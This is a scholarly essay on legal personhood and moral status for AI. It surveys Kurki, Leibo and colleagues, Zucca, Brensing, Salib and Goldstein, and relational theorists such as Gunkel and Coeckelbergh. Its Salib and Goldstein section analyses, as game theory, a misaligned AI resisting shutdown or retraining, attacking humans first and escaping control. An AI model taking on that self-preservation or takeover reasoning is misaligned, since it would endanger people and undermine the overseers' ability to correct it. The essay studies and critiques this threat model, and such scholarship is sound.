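Kurki, who treats legal personhood as a cluster of incidents, thinks the creation view overlooks the question of who holds the rights. In *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, he argues that idols and bodies of water are not legal persons, whatever any legislature or court declares, because they lack ultimate value and so cannot hold claims.

The term "ultimate value" comes from Joseph Raz, who distinguishes it from instrumental and intrinsic value. A computer has instrumental value because it is useful. A painting can have intrinsic value, since it may be worth having apart from its effects, but it is still valuable to somebody. Ultimate value belongs to whoever the painting is good for, and the value of everything else derives from it. Kurki thinks only sentient beings have it. Christine Korsgaard similarly distinguishes petrol, which is good for a car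 because it helps the car run, from food, which is good for an animal that experiences its own condition. Someone who neglects a plant she has a duty to water may have done wrong, but on Kurki's view she hasn't wronged the plant.

Kurki argues that a passive legal person must be able to hold claims, and that breaching a claim wrongs whoever holds it. Only a being with a stake in how things go can be wronged. On this view, rivers and idols have no such stake, so they cannot be passive legal persons. They cannot be active ones either, because they form no intentions. If the Whanganui floods a farm, it makes no sense to ask whether the river foresaw the damage. Kurki allows for companies by arguing that organised human groups can have shared purposes and interests, though only because their members are sentient.

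Kurki also answers the familiar argument that if a company can be a legal person, anything can. "Apple Inc." may refer to a bundle of rights and duties, which he calls a legal platform, or to the organisation that holds the bundle. If companies are bundles, they show only that bundles can be legal persons, and a river isn't a bundle. If they are organisations, they show only that organised groups of people can be legal persons.

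Kurki tests the claim that lawmakers' word is final by imagining a corrupt elite that sets up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster. They declare it a god, give it public money and appoint themselves to speak for it. A judge might have to write as if the monster existed in order to apply the law. But a theorist explaining the arrangement would surely say that the elite had found a way to pay themselves.

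Kurki accepts that the Whanganui statute is valid law and does not want to repeal it. He thinks it can be justified as a fiction because legal language carries symbolic weight. For example, a country that gave same-sex couples every right of marriage but called the result a civil partnership might still be discriminating. He claims that the river's representatives really owe their duties to a group, the sentient beings that depend on the river. Boot (2026), in *Rights of Nature*, agrees that rivers cannot bear rights but is less sympathetic to the project, partly because appeals to such rights have typically failed in court.

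### What defenders can answer

The legal theorist Michael Hartney holds that a legal right is whatever a competent authority says it is. If a statute gives trees rights, then trees have legal rights, even if philosophers find the idea of trees having moral rights absurd. Kurki replies that a legislature cannot settle by decree which analysis of ownership is correct, and that the same should go for personhood. This is fair, but Hartney needs only the weaker claim that a legislature can decide who has which legal positions.

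A follower of Kelsen would reject the question. Kurki assumes that every bundle of rights must belong to something underneath it that could be wronged. This follows from the interest theory of rights, which will theorists reject. Kelsen thinks there is nothing underneath the bundle even for a human being, so it is no objection that there is nothing underneath the river's. Tomasz Pietrzykowski, another legal theorist, requires only that other people be able to treat the entity as a separate holder of rights or duties, and worshippers and courts have treated idols that way for generations.

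Kurki's theory also has an awkward result for human beings who are not sentient, such as people in a permanent coma and infants born without most of the brain. The law treats them as persons, but Kurki calls these cases exceedingly difficult and allows that one possible conclusion is that such people cannot hold rights. Many lawyers would reject the theory rather than accept that. The creation view avoids the problem because it holds that the law has made these people persons and that no further fact about them is necessary.

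Campaigners for the rights of nature tend to argue from history. IACL-AIDC Blog's *Can Nature Have Rights?* (2022) compares their movement with the campaigns that turned slaves and married women from property into holders of rights. The comparison shows that legal categories can change and that people are often too sure about who can hold rights. But slaves were suffering while they were legally property, and abolitionists could cite that suffering. The comparison lacks its most important part if rivers cannot suffer or be wronged. If they can, the case for their rights rests on what rivers are rather than on the law's power to create legal persons.

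Whanganui Iwi believe that the river is alive and that people have responsibilities to it. Kurki says that we can respect this belief without adopting it, and that legal theorists should use the best available account of reality. His position is consistent, but it requires the tribe to translate its claim into somebody else's terms, roughly as the litigation over the riverbed did.

Much of the dispute is about words, since both sides can agree on who may sue, who pays and who holds the land. They disagree about who is owed the duties, which could matter in practice. Suppose a new dam would damage the river but bring cheap electricity to the people living beside it. The electricity counts in favour of the dam if the representatives owe their duties to everyone who depends on the river, but it is harder to see why it should if they owe them to the river itself. The Act is unclear on this, because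 it requires the representatives to act in the river's interests but defines "health and well-being" to include economic health.

Kurki's analysis fits the idol better than the judgment's language. Shaw wanted a next friend to represent the idol because its interests might differ from those of the brothers fighting over it. But the only interests he could describe in any detail were those of worshippers, especially the women who had no part in managing the idol. A next friend would presumably have to ask the worshippers what the idol needed.

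### Whose interests the law was serving

Legal systems have given standing to companies, ships, idols and the Whanganui River without first establishing that any of them was conscious or rational, as Kelsen and Dewey would expect. The reasons officials gave are mostly about people. Company law is supposed to help investors and the wider economy, the arrest of ships protects victims and creditors, and the law of idols protects a community's worship. The Whanganui settlement also makes amends to a wronged people, though it is the only one of the four cases in which the law officially describes the entity itself as alive. These reasons would make little sense if investors, worshippers and tribes did not themselves matter.

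Kelsen would not have regarded this as a defect in his theory, because he never meant to explain why anyone should have legal standing. His method describes a slave code and a modern civil code equally well, since both are systems of norms. A jurist can use it to show that a certain man was property and not a person under the slave code, but must look elsewhere for a reason to call the code unjust.

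## Arguments from usefulness and cooperation

Kelsen's method can describe any set of legal persons, but a legislature cannot use it to decide whether to add another. One way to decide is by what the addition would achieve. On this view, an AI system should have standing if that would solve a problem, and only as much standing as the problem requires. *Beyond Personhood* supports this view by tracing legal personhood from Roman law to the present and arguing that the status has served goals of governance rather than reflecting moral agency.

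Supporters of this view worry mainly that AI systems may cause harm for which no human is answerable, and that people may come into violent conflict with AI systems whose goals are incompatible with their own.

### A bundle of obligations with an address

The most general version of the view comes from Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*. Leibo and most of his co-authors work at Google DeepMind. They define personhood as an "addressable bundle of obligations", which includes what the entity owes others (its responsibilities) and what others owe it (its rights). An entity is addressable if people can identify it, communicate with it and impose consequences on it. Humans are addressable through their bodies, names and identity papers, and companies through their registered offices. An AI agent might be addressable through an entry in an official register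 or a cryptographic address. The proposal concerns long-running agents that remember past dealings and adapt to them, because it is hard to hold a system to its obligations if it forgets every exchange.

The idea of taking the bundle apart comes from Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation systems. She and Edella Schlager showed that property consists of separable rights, so someone may have the right to use land but not to sell it. Leibo and colleagues treat personhood the same way. A community could make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious. Kurki also treats legal personhood as a cluster, but unlike Leibo and colleagues, he thinks that only a being with interests can hold claims.

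Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI system that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. Its owner dies, it runs for years, and then it does some damage, perhaps by manipulating a market. Developers around the world contributed to its open-source code, so no one developer is clearly to blame. Leibo and colleagues would treat the system as admiralty law treats a ship with an absent owner. A court could seize its operating funds or "arrest" its software. They would assemble a different bundle, mostly duties of care like those owed to the Whanganui River, for an AI system that several generations of a family had come to regard as an elder.

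The ownerless agent is a real difficulty for the law, but seizing its funds doesn't require personhood, just as English courts can arrest a ship without treating it as the defendant. Personhood would be more useful if the agent had to deal with people in its own name. A supplier who contracts with it needs someone to sue, and a judgment helps the supplier only if the agent has assets that a court can reach. According to Brensing's *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and her co-author Andrew Koh make such assets a condition of any scheme of personhood for AI agents.

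### Leaving out consciousness and rationality

Leibo and colleagues are philosophical pragmatists, meaning they judge a way of talking by its usefulness for some purpose, not by whether it matches reality. Following William James, they ask whether a distinction makes a practical difference. In their view, societies made the concept of a person and changed it when they needed to, rather than discovering what a person is. Aristotle thought that neither women nor slaves could take part in the moral and political life of the city, and only some cultures treat the individual as the main holder of rights.

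They also argue that anyone who bases personhood on consciousness or rationality must classify each entity as either a full person or a mere thing. They think this would suit AI badly because some systems will be property while similar ones operate on their own.

But this doesn't follow, because the properties view is also compatible with taking the bundle apart, though it limits which parts a community may withhold. Someone who thinks sentience matters can hold that it gives a being a claim against torment but no claim to vote. Alexander and Simon base an AI person's rights on what it is, and still argue that the law could require an off-switch.

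James's test would also make consciousness relevant if an agent suffers when a court "arrests" its software, because the suffering is a practical difference, at least for the agent. This would be true even if nobody knew how to detect consciousness. Leibo and colleagues could reply that the community decides whether to count this difference. They hold that a community makes something a person by treating it as one, and that calling an AI system a person is a political claim about which obligations should come first. On their view, a community that ignored the agent's suffering would have adopted a norm that others might want to change, but it would not have made a factual mistake about who is a person.

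### Who pays when the machine is liable

If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to sue the car. Chesterman raises this objection to the European Parliament's 2017 suggestion that advanced robots might become "electronic persons", drawing on an article from the same year by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant. If the car owned nothing, the pedestrian could win in court but collect no damages. Engineers could build autonomy into a product and then disclaim responsibility for what it did.

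Chesterman also doubts that commerce requires AI systems to be legal persons. Software already makes contracts, and the law binds its users to them. He would prefer to make code traceable, impose strict oversight duties and require financial security against harm.

One reply is that the law could require every AI entity to hold some capital. This may fail, according to a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026), because creating an AI entity costs almost nothing. An owner can therefore split one business among many entities, each with little money.

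For example, suppose a business with $1 million of assets runs ten AI agents. Each year there is a 2% chance that one of them causes an accident costing $1 million, and a safety check costing $10,000 a year would prevent it. The expected harm is $20,000 a year, so the check is worth buying. If one company holds all the assets, its owner could lose $1 million and will pay for the check. If the owner instead gives each agent its own company with $100,000, the legal minimum, an accident can cost him at most $100,000. His expected loss is then $2,000 a year, less than the price of the check, so he skips it. The victim of an accident collects a tenth of what she is owed, even though every company has obeyed the capital rule and the business has as much capital as before.

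All ten agents may also run on the same model. If one defect makes each of them cause a $1 million accident, the victims are owed $10 million and the companies have $1 million between them. Merging the companies would not help, and insurance works poorly when the losses happen at the same time. The developer was in the best position to prevent the defect, but Zucca says developers bear only a small fraction of such harm under current rules. To give them the right incentive, the law would have to make them bear nearly all of the loss that the companies using the model cannot pay.

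Capital rules can miss this danger too. One standard that insurance regulators use requires a firm to be able to meet its losses with 99.5% probability, or in all but about one year in 200. A shared failure that happens once in 500 years could fall outside this standard, in which case a company would earn almost nothing by preventing it.

Zucca allows that limited liability for AI entities could work if the law added together the liabilities of entities under common control, made developers liable for defects in their models and required them to hold capital to pay claims. But these remedies rely on the people and ordinary companies behind the AI entity, who would supply most of the money. Registering an AI entity under a name is not enough to make it accountable when anyone can register thousands. The case for AI personhood as a liability device is strongest for an agent that has its own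 assets and no traceable owner or developer, and such agents may be rare.

### A company inside a company

Brensing proposes a design that uses existing company law. An AI system would act through an operating company with a stated purpose. A holding company under human control would sit above the operating company and carry the ultimate liability. A pilot using EU limited companies is in preparation.

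The proposal takes no position on whether AI systems are conscious. Brensing separates moral status from what he calls legal agency, which concerns how we organise responsibility. He applies the precautionary principle from environmental policy, which holds that serious possible harm can justify preventive measures before the science is settled. He claims that one advantage of legal agency is that a state can grant it conditionally and later revoke it, whereas people don't usually think of moral status as revocable.

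Brensing argues that blaming developers and owners becomes a formality once a system makes its own decisions, yet his design assigns the final liability to a holding company whose human managers may not have made those decisions either. This rule may be sensible, since it gives the managers a reason to supervise the system. But a legislature could impose the same liability on them without treating the AI system as a legal actor.

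It is also hard to remain agnostic about consciousness. Brensing says that if AI systems turned out to have experiences or interests, our relations with them should rest on fair cooperation rather than unilateral control. The holding company is a form of control. Alexander and colleagues object to using the company model for conscious beings because such a being would be working for a business that other people could close. Reversibility, which is a safeguard if the system feels nothing, may be a serious threat to a conscious system.

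The human holding company is partly a response to critics of machine-run companies. Brensing reports that the legal scholar Shawn Bayern thinks an autonomous system could already set up a limited liability company under US law, because the requirements do not explicitly mention human agency. Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, replied that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes, and would undermine democratic control. Hoel and Aguirre also oppose such companies because they fear humans would lose control. Brensing's design meets the objection only if the people in charge of the holding company make real decisions rather than approve whatever the system proposes.

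### Why each side might strike first

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) make a more ambitious argument from usefulness, which is that giving AI systems certain rights could help prevent a catastrophe for humans. They are concerned with systems that pursue goals that conflict with ours, reason strategically and have "moderate" power. People could not reliably control such a system, but the system would risk a great deal by fighting people.

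Under current law, the system would be its developer's property. The developer would have reason to shut down or retrain even a partly misaligned system, because one that shares 40% of the developer's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. The system would have reason to resist, since it could not pursue its current goals after being shut down or retrained. Governments would probably help the developer, so the system would have reason to target everyone who might intervene. Each side would also have an incentive to disable the other permanently, to prevent retaliation.

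Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game in which humans and AI systems can each attack or ignore the other. A human attack could be a shutdown, retraining or total control. In each cell, the first number is the AI systems' payoff and the second is the humans'.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

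If humans attack, the AI systems get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring humans. If humans ignore the AI systems, the systems get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring humans. Whatever humans do, the AI systems do better by attacking, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

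Threatening the AI systems with punishment would add little, since they already expect people to destroy them. A law against deleting them that still let people exploit their work might do more, though the resulting peace would be unequal. If the systems obeyed, they would get 1,500 instead of nothing, and humans would get 3,500 instead of 5,000. The systems would choose to obey because fighting would get them only 1,000, and humans would choose to exploit them because leaving them alone would bring humans only 3,000.

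This peace depends on the exact numbers. The law in effect transfers 1,500 from humans to AI systems. Any such transfer must exceed 1,000, or the systems will fight, and it must leave humans with more than 3,000. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no transfer could meet both conditions, even though the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma. The AI systems would also have reason to doubt that the law would last, because humans would gain by repealing it.

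### Trade in place of war

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue those who harm them, rights that companies already have. A system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use for its own goals. Courts can enforce a contract like that, but a contract not to go to war would be useless, because if one side broke it there might be no court left to hear the case.

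They illustrate this with a small sale. If the seller delivers and the buyer pays, each gets 3. If one party takes the other's goods or money and gives nothing in return, the cheater gets 5 and the victim gets 0. If neither performs, each gets 1. This is another prisoner's dilemma, so without enforceable contracts no sale takes place. If a court can award damages, the cheater and the victim each end up with 2, so both parties do better by keeping the bargain.

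A successful attack yields 5,000 and ends the game. Trade between people and AI systems yields each side only 3 per round, but it can be repeated, and after 1,667 rounds each side has earned 5,001.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI systems trade | 0, 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Salib and Goldstein's argument gives no role to moral status. They say it makes no difference whether the systems are conscious or can suffer, because only their behavior matters. But the systems do need the functional capacities to pursue goals, plan, respond to incentives and make bargains that benefit them. Some present-day systems agree to foolish bargains, and Salib and Goldstein compare them to children, who can cancel their contracts in most US states. Neither a newborn nor a dog could earn standing by this argument.

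The rights would also be limited. Salib and Goldstein think AI systems would be more dangerous if they had rights to privacy, to reproduce and to improve themselves. They make no strong prediction about political rights, but they point out that foreigners often have secure property and contract rights but no vote, as the nurse does.

### The assumptions that carry the result

Salib and Goldstein say that the exact payoffs don't matter, only the relationship between them. The size of the gain from a single trade relative to the prize for attacking matters a great deal. Their total of 5,001 counts a gain in the last round as fully as a gain in the first. They suggest that discounting later gains would generally just require more rounds, but this is true only if the players are patient enough. If each round is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series of gains of 3 adds up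 to only 3,000. For more rounds to be enough with these payoffs, the discount must be less than 0.06% per round. That is easy to satisfy if a round takes a day, since it allows a discount of about 20% a year, but very hard if a round takes a year. A small chance in every round that trade will break down has the same effect as impatience.

The players also must not know which round will be last. If they did, each would want to attack in that round, and so would have no reason to keep the peace in the round before.

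Even for a player with unlimited patience, trade is not always the best choice, because it is still better to attack an opponent that attacks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the new game is a "stag hunt", in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both stable, so each side must guess what the other will do. If peace is worth 5,001, a player should choose it only if the chance that the other will attack is below about one in a thousand. If peace is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 rounds without discounting, the player can accept a chance of up to 50%. Trust matters least when the gains from trade are very large. To build trust, Salib and Goldstein suggest granting rights while AI systems are still weak and humans could take what the systems produce. The gesture would be more believable because humans would be giving up something they could have taken.

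Another assumption is that human beings will have something to sell. Comparative advantage makes this more plausible than it sounds. In their example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could prepare her tax return in half an hour, giving up $500 in income. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so the lawyer saves money by hiring her. Similarly, an AI system that was better than people at everything might still pay them to maintain its servers so that it could spend its own resources on more valuable work.

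Whether a system would do so depends on what it is short of. A system short of advanced computer chips could gain by hiring people, because people don't need chips to live. But people do need energy, and Salib and Goldstein accept that a system short of it would have a strong incentive to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

The model also fixes the gain from attacking at 5,000, however long the two sides trade. Trade makes both sides richer, so there should be more to seize. Salib and Goldstein's general answer is that war destroys much of what the two sides are fighting over. If it destroys 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both do better under any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%. But the division each side would accept depends on its chance of winning. If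 the AI systems had a 90% chance, they could expect 72% from fighting, so peace would leave humans with less than 28%.

*From Conflict to Coexistence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, praises the proposal but objects that its game simplifies a complex landscape by assuming a unified humanity, a single AI and two moves for each. Salib and Goldstein reply that copies of one AI system with identical goals would act as one player. The assumption of a unified humanity is harder to defend because, by their own account, a developer that shuts down a system keeps the benefit while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. A single company might therefore start a war that was bad for humanity as a whole. This is a reason to want laws that restrain developers, but it also means the payoffs to "humans" may not predict what any particular human will do.

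The evidence that trade promotes peace comes from human groups. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review of research on trade between countries found about twice as many studies linking it to peace as to conflict. These findings make it plausible that trade promotes peace, but they are weaker evidence about a trading partner that can copy itself and may soon be far more capable than it is now.

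### Rights and human control

An AI system with property could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights would increase the danger if a moderately powerful system used them to become so strong that it had nothing to fear from people or to gain by trading with them. They would make its rights conditional on duties. The law might forbid it to improve itself without human oversight or to invest in weapons, and require it to report how it uses its computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped the system escape control, even if the violation had harmed nobody yet. This arrangement gives the system something to lose, but requires an authority that can detect violations and collect the penalties. A system that could hide its wealth among thousands of companies, as human owners can in Zucca's account, would be difficult to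 punish.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that rights are more likely to reduce the overall risk than to increase it. They reason that without rights a moderately powerful AI system would almost certainly attack, so at worst rights postpone a war, although the postponed war might be more destructive. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that an attack is almost certain without rights, and they allow that the situation without rights might already be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In that case peace would be possible while AI systems remained property, and humans could give up control for little benefit by granting them wealth. Hoel and Aguirre's worry would then be hard to answer. Chesterman has a similar concern about legal persons in general, and asks whether humanity "will still control the pen" that draws the circle around them.

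### When standing stops being useful

Salib and Goldstein treat AI rights somewhat like a company, which its owners can wind up once it has served its purpose. They think that because AI rights exist for human safety, overriding those rights to keep humans safe "has lower moral stakes" than overriding the rights of an accused human.

Granting AI systems rights only while they are convenient could be self-defeating, because a system that expects to lose its rights has less reason to cooperate now. Salib and Goldstein make this objection to laws against deletion, and contract rights avoid it only while trade remains profitable. A legislature that wanted the benefits of cooperation might therefore have to make the rights very difficult to repeal. If trade later became unprofitable, a future legislature might still keep them to protect its reputation with other trading partners. If it had no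 other partners to worry about, usefulness would give it no reason to keep them.

Under this model, the same reasoning applies to humans and AI systems. AI systems have reason to respect human property and lives because people are useful to trade with or costly to fight. If people became neither, AI systems would lose that reason.

Functional standing can also leave its holder's underlying status unchanged. Under Roman law a slave had no legal personality, but he could do business with a fund called the *peculium*, which his master let him manage. This was useful to masters and to the people who traded with their slaves, but it did not free the slave. Chesterman reports that some writers have taken the arrangement as a model for AI.

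All of these proposals also depend on a view about who should benefit. Leibo and colleagues judge a concept by whether it is useful for some purpose, which leaves open whose purpose. *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay against AI personhood, attributes to the legal scholar Christopher Stone the view that legal personhood is a construction that works for the legal system and for the individuals and values it serves. Zucca wants owners and developers to take proper care because accidents have victims. Salib and Goldstein call human survival and flourishing an extremely important goal, and add that the welfare of AI systems may eventually matter as well. These arguments don't rely on the moral properties of the AI system that receives the rights, but they do assume that somebody's interests count.

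One could try to remove that assumption by reading the game literally, so that each side has payoffs, nobody matters morally, and rights are the terms of a truce. But a truce includes only those who can fight or have something to trade. The states that turned away stateless refugees in the 1930s neither feared them as an enemy nor wanted their labour. On this reading, a government has more reason to grant rights to a dangerous machine than to a refugee at its border.

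## Arguments from relationship and recognition

People often care about others who can neither threaten them nor offer them anything, and sometimes about machines. Barrow's *Thinking unwise* describes soldiers who grew so attached to a military robot named Boomer that they awarded it two medals and held a funeral for it. A defender of the properties view would say that their grief was real but that Boomer had no moral status. Relational theorists object to the starting point of this verdict, because they think standing arises from how beings meet and live together and cannot be determined from the features of one of them.

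### Coeckelbergh's doubts about properties

The best-known defenders of this view are Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher in Vienna, and David Gunkel, who teaches communication in Illinois. They object to inferring a being's status from its properties, mainly because they think nobody knows enough to make the inference.

Philosophers disagree about which property grounds moral status. Some choose sentience, and others choose consciousness or autonomy. Gunkel infers from this disagreement that properties are a poor ground for moral status, but the inference is weak because people also disagree about which relationships matter.

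Philosophers who agree on a property may still set different thresholds for it, and the choice of threshold determines which machines qualify. Barrow's example is autonomy. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders count a system as autonomous if it can change its state without directly responding to anything, which a clock arguably does. Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä also require it to perceive its surroundings and learn from experience, which rules out the clock.

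If standing depends on an intrinsic property such as sentience, someone must determine whether a particular being has it. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) ask how anyone knows that a given AI system lacks sentience, and what entitles humans to decide the status of everything else.

In a 2010 passage quoted in Sætra's *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights* (2021), Coeckelbergh proposed going by a being's features as we experience them, within a concrete relationship and the society around it, instead of requiring certain knowledge of its real features. In their restatement, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that people first settle who counts in the course of living together and then "find" the properties that seem to justify that decision, which reverses the order in the usual account.

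Suppose a family names a piglet and keeps it in the house, while its litter-mate grows up on an industrial farm. The family comes to see the first piglet as someone. The farm company sees the second as raw material, partly because of the vocabulary of the business, the design of the sheds and the lack of daily contact. Coeckelbergh calls social relations, language and technology "conditions of possibility" for ascribing moral status, because they shape how a being appears to us before we reason about it. He has recently added that language partly creates moral status, since people declare it as well as describe it.

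This is a believable account of how people come to treat two similar pigs so differently. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also want to use it critically, by examining the conditions that "deface" animals and turn a "who" into a "what". But a farm can deface a pig only if the pig was already a "who", and the farm pig's relationships with people don't make it one. The obvious reason to think it was a "who" is that it is just like the pig in the house.

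According to *On the Social-Relational Moral Standing of AI*, Gunkel defends direct standing for robots, whereas Coeckelbergh gives them indirect standing that derives from their value to human beings, who are valuable in themselves. Coeckelbergh's version therefore does not depend on the robot's own moral properties, but it still depends on those of human beings.

### Gunkel and the face of the other

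Gunkel takes his main idea from the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Western philosophers have usually asked what something is before asking how to treat it, but Levinas thought ethics came first. In his view, when I meet another person, her face makes a demand on me before I know anything about her, and I am responsible for how I answer before I can check whether she qualifies for moral concern.

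Levinas meant human faces, but Gunkel deliberately goes beyond him and holds that "anything might take on a face", including an animal or a robot. One of his examples is Jibo, a home robot whose makers advertised it as something between a thing and a family member. People who live with such a machine have to respond to it somehow, and on Gunkel's view its status is settled by that response and its role in the household, not by what happens inside it.

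It is unclear how much of Levinas's view remains after this change. For Levinas, the face carries a definite command, above all not to kill, so a murderer has disobeyed it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh say that we are obligated to respond to something before we know what it is, but this does not tell us how to respond. Someone who decides Jibo is an appliance and puts it in a cupboard has also responded. In a passage quoted in *Whether to Save a Robot or a Human*, Gunkel says that status depends on how the other comes before us and on "how we decide" to respond. If we decide how to respond, it is hard to see what the other's face demands of us.

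### Recognition that has to be mutual

Another tradition makes standing depend on a reciprocal relationship. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel argued that a person can become fully conscious of themselves as a free subject only if another subject recognises them as one. In *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he imagines two people who each demand this recognition and risk their lives fighting for it, until one gives in and becomes the other's servant. The master is then recognised only by someone he does not respect, so the recognition is worth little to him. Recognition works only if each side accepts the other as able to give it.

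The German philosopher Axel Honneth builds on Hegel's earlier lectures at Jena, which describe a fight over property. Juchniewicz (2024), in *Towards (Unilateral) Recognition of “the Technological Other”*, explains that Honneth thinks the fight itself shows that each side already regards the other as someone with claims, since nobody struggles for recognition with an object such as a fallen tree. Honneth distinguishes three forms of recognition. Love and care within a family give people self-confidence. Legal recognition gives them self-respect by treating them as equal holders of rights who can answer for what they do. Solidarity gives them esteem for their particular work and abilities. Violence, exclusion from legal protection and social isolation damage people by denying them these forms of recognition.

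Honneth's account explains why legal standing matters to the person who has it, apart from the benefits it brings. It also gives recognition a purpose, so a community cannot grant or refuse it arbitrarily. But that purpose comes from the fact that human beings need recognition to develop and are harmed without it. Although relationships provide the recognition, people have a claim to it because they are vulnerable. This is close to a properties view, though the property is a need that people can only meet together.

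A requirement of mutual recognition would exclude a newborn, who cannot recognise anyone. Honneth can include her by starting with love, since parents care for a baby long before she can return their regard, and their care helps her become someone who can. This approach works less well for a person who will never develop that ability, and it would exclude Boomer altogether.

### Recognition that goes only one way

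Nolen Gertz, a philosopher of technology, has tried to bring robots within Hegel's account. According to Juchniewicz, Gertz argues that the other party needs only to *appear* conscious, because the struggle for recognition is mainly about finding out who we are. His example is the bomb-disposal robots of the Iraq war, which American soldiers called their buddies and sometimes risked their lives to save. Gertz thinks the soldiers felt solidarity with machines that did the same job.

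Juchniewicz objects that a cash machine does a bank clerk's job, but nobody would risk her life for a cash machine. She thinks vulnerability and resistance explain the soldiers' behaviour better. An enemy can destroy a robot, but only by using force, and seeing this happen awakens the aversion people feel to the suffering of other beings, whether or not the robot feels anything. (A locked safe also resists destruction, so the explanation probably needs something more, such as the robot's movements or the time the soldiers had spent with it.)

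She relies on Arto Laitinen's idea of "adequate regard" to conclude that recognition need not be mutual. On this account, B can recognise A even if A knows nothing about it and could never recognise B. People can give adequate regard to animals, institutions and works of art. But Laitinen adds that recognition "must be responsiveness to normatively relevant features". An attitude counts as adequate regard only if the features that warrant it are present, so we would have to know which of Boomer's features were relevant before we could say that the soldiers had recognised anything. Dropping the requirement of reciprocity makes the other party's properties more important, since they are all that party contributes to the relationship.

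### A person through other persons

Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition, expresses a relational idea of personhood in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. Its interpreters also disagree about reciprocity. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti, writing in 1984 about African thought more broadly, held that nobody is born a full person. A child becomes one by growing into the life of a community and taking on its obligations, and can do this well or badly. He opposed rights for animals, which cannot take part in such a life.

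The philosopher Thaddeus Metz gives a more inclusive account based on friendly or communal relationships, in which people share a way of life and care about each other's good. A being that can take part in such a relationship as both giver and recipient has full moral status, while one that can only be a recipient, as many animals can, has partial status. A being needs only the capacity for such a relationship, so an abandoned child whom nobody loves still qualifies. This protects the child, but it means that status again depends largely on a capacity of the individual.

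When South Africa's Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty in 1995, Justice Pius Langa found both ideas in ubuntu. He wrote that a community owes each member unconditional respect, and that each member has a corresponding duty to respect the others. On this view, the community still owes respect to a murderer who has failed in that duty.

Coeckelbergh has considered what it would mean to build a robot that belonged to an ubuntu culture. On Menkiti's account, the robot would have to take on and fulfil obligations, a much harder test than the one Boomer passed. Ubuntu therefore gives Gunkel and Coeckelbergh less support than they might hope, even though ubuntu thinkers also oppose defining persons in isolation.

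### Pencils and burning houses

In *Is it time for robot rights?*, Vincent Müller (2021) argues that the relational argument proves far too much. He takes its main premise to be that if I feel responsible for something, then it has moral status. Many people feel responsible for robots. But Müller likes nice pencils and feels responsible for treating them with care, so by the same reasoning pencils have moral status. He thinks replacing "I" with "we" doesn't help, because a society of pencil-worshippers could ask visitors to respect its customs but couldn't ask them to believe that pencils can be wronged. He thinks requiring people to endorse the feeling after reflection doesn't help either.

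Müller accepts that the feelings are real and common. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving, and nearly everyone described the shapes as living beings, mostly as persons. He also accepts that it can be wrong to step on someone's pencil, teddy bear or religious symbol. But the wrong is done to the owner or believer, so the object has what he calls a derived moral status. This would explain why a stranger shouldn't have kicked Boomer in front of the soldiers.

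Müller's most important distinction is between what we have good grounds to believe and what is true. He uses it against John Danaher, who argues that if a robot behaves roughly like a being with moral status, we should give it the same status. Müller then argues that relational theories, like Danaher's view, let people's beliefs and attitudes determine the facts.

Relational theorists explain a good deal about how people come to respond to others, but they often write as if this settled whether anyone is there to respond to. These questions are separate, and both differ from whether the response is reasonable. Suppose a woman hears screams from a burning house and runs in. She hasn't established that anyone inside is conscious, so her response comes before knowledge, much as Levinas describes. If she finds only a radio playing, she will still think she was right to go in, but she will no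 longer think there was someone to rescue.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that "anything goes" is a caricature of their view. They quote the rhetorician Robert Scott, who takes relativism to mean that people must establish standards together and keep renewing them. Coeckelbergh adds that a moral status established by a community is a social fact that no individual can wish away, and that only some claims about status make sense in a given language and culture. This is a good reply to the example of the single pencil-lover, but it doesn't answer the example of the society of pencil-worshippers, because that society's customs may be as stable as any other's.

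Money is also a social fact. A banknote is worth what people accept it for, and a whole country cannot be mistaken about whether its currency is money. Relational theorists must say either that moral status works the same way, so a community could not be wrong about the status of its slaves, or that some standard applies to communities' judgments too. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh need such a standard because they plainly want to condemn colonial and patriarchal exclusion.

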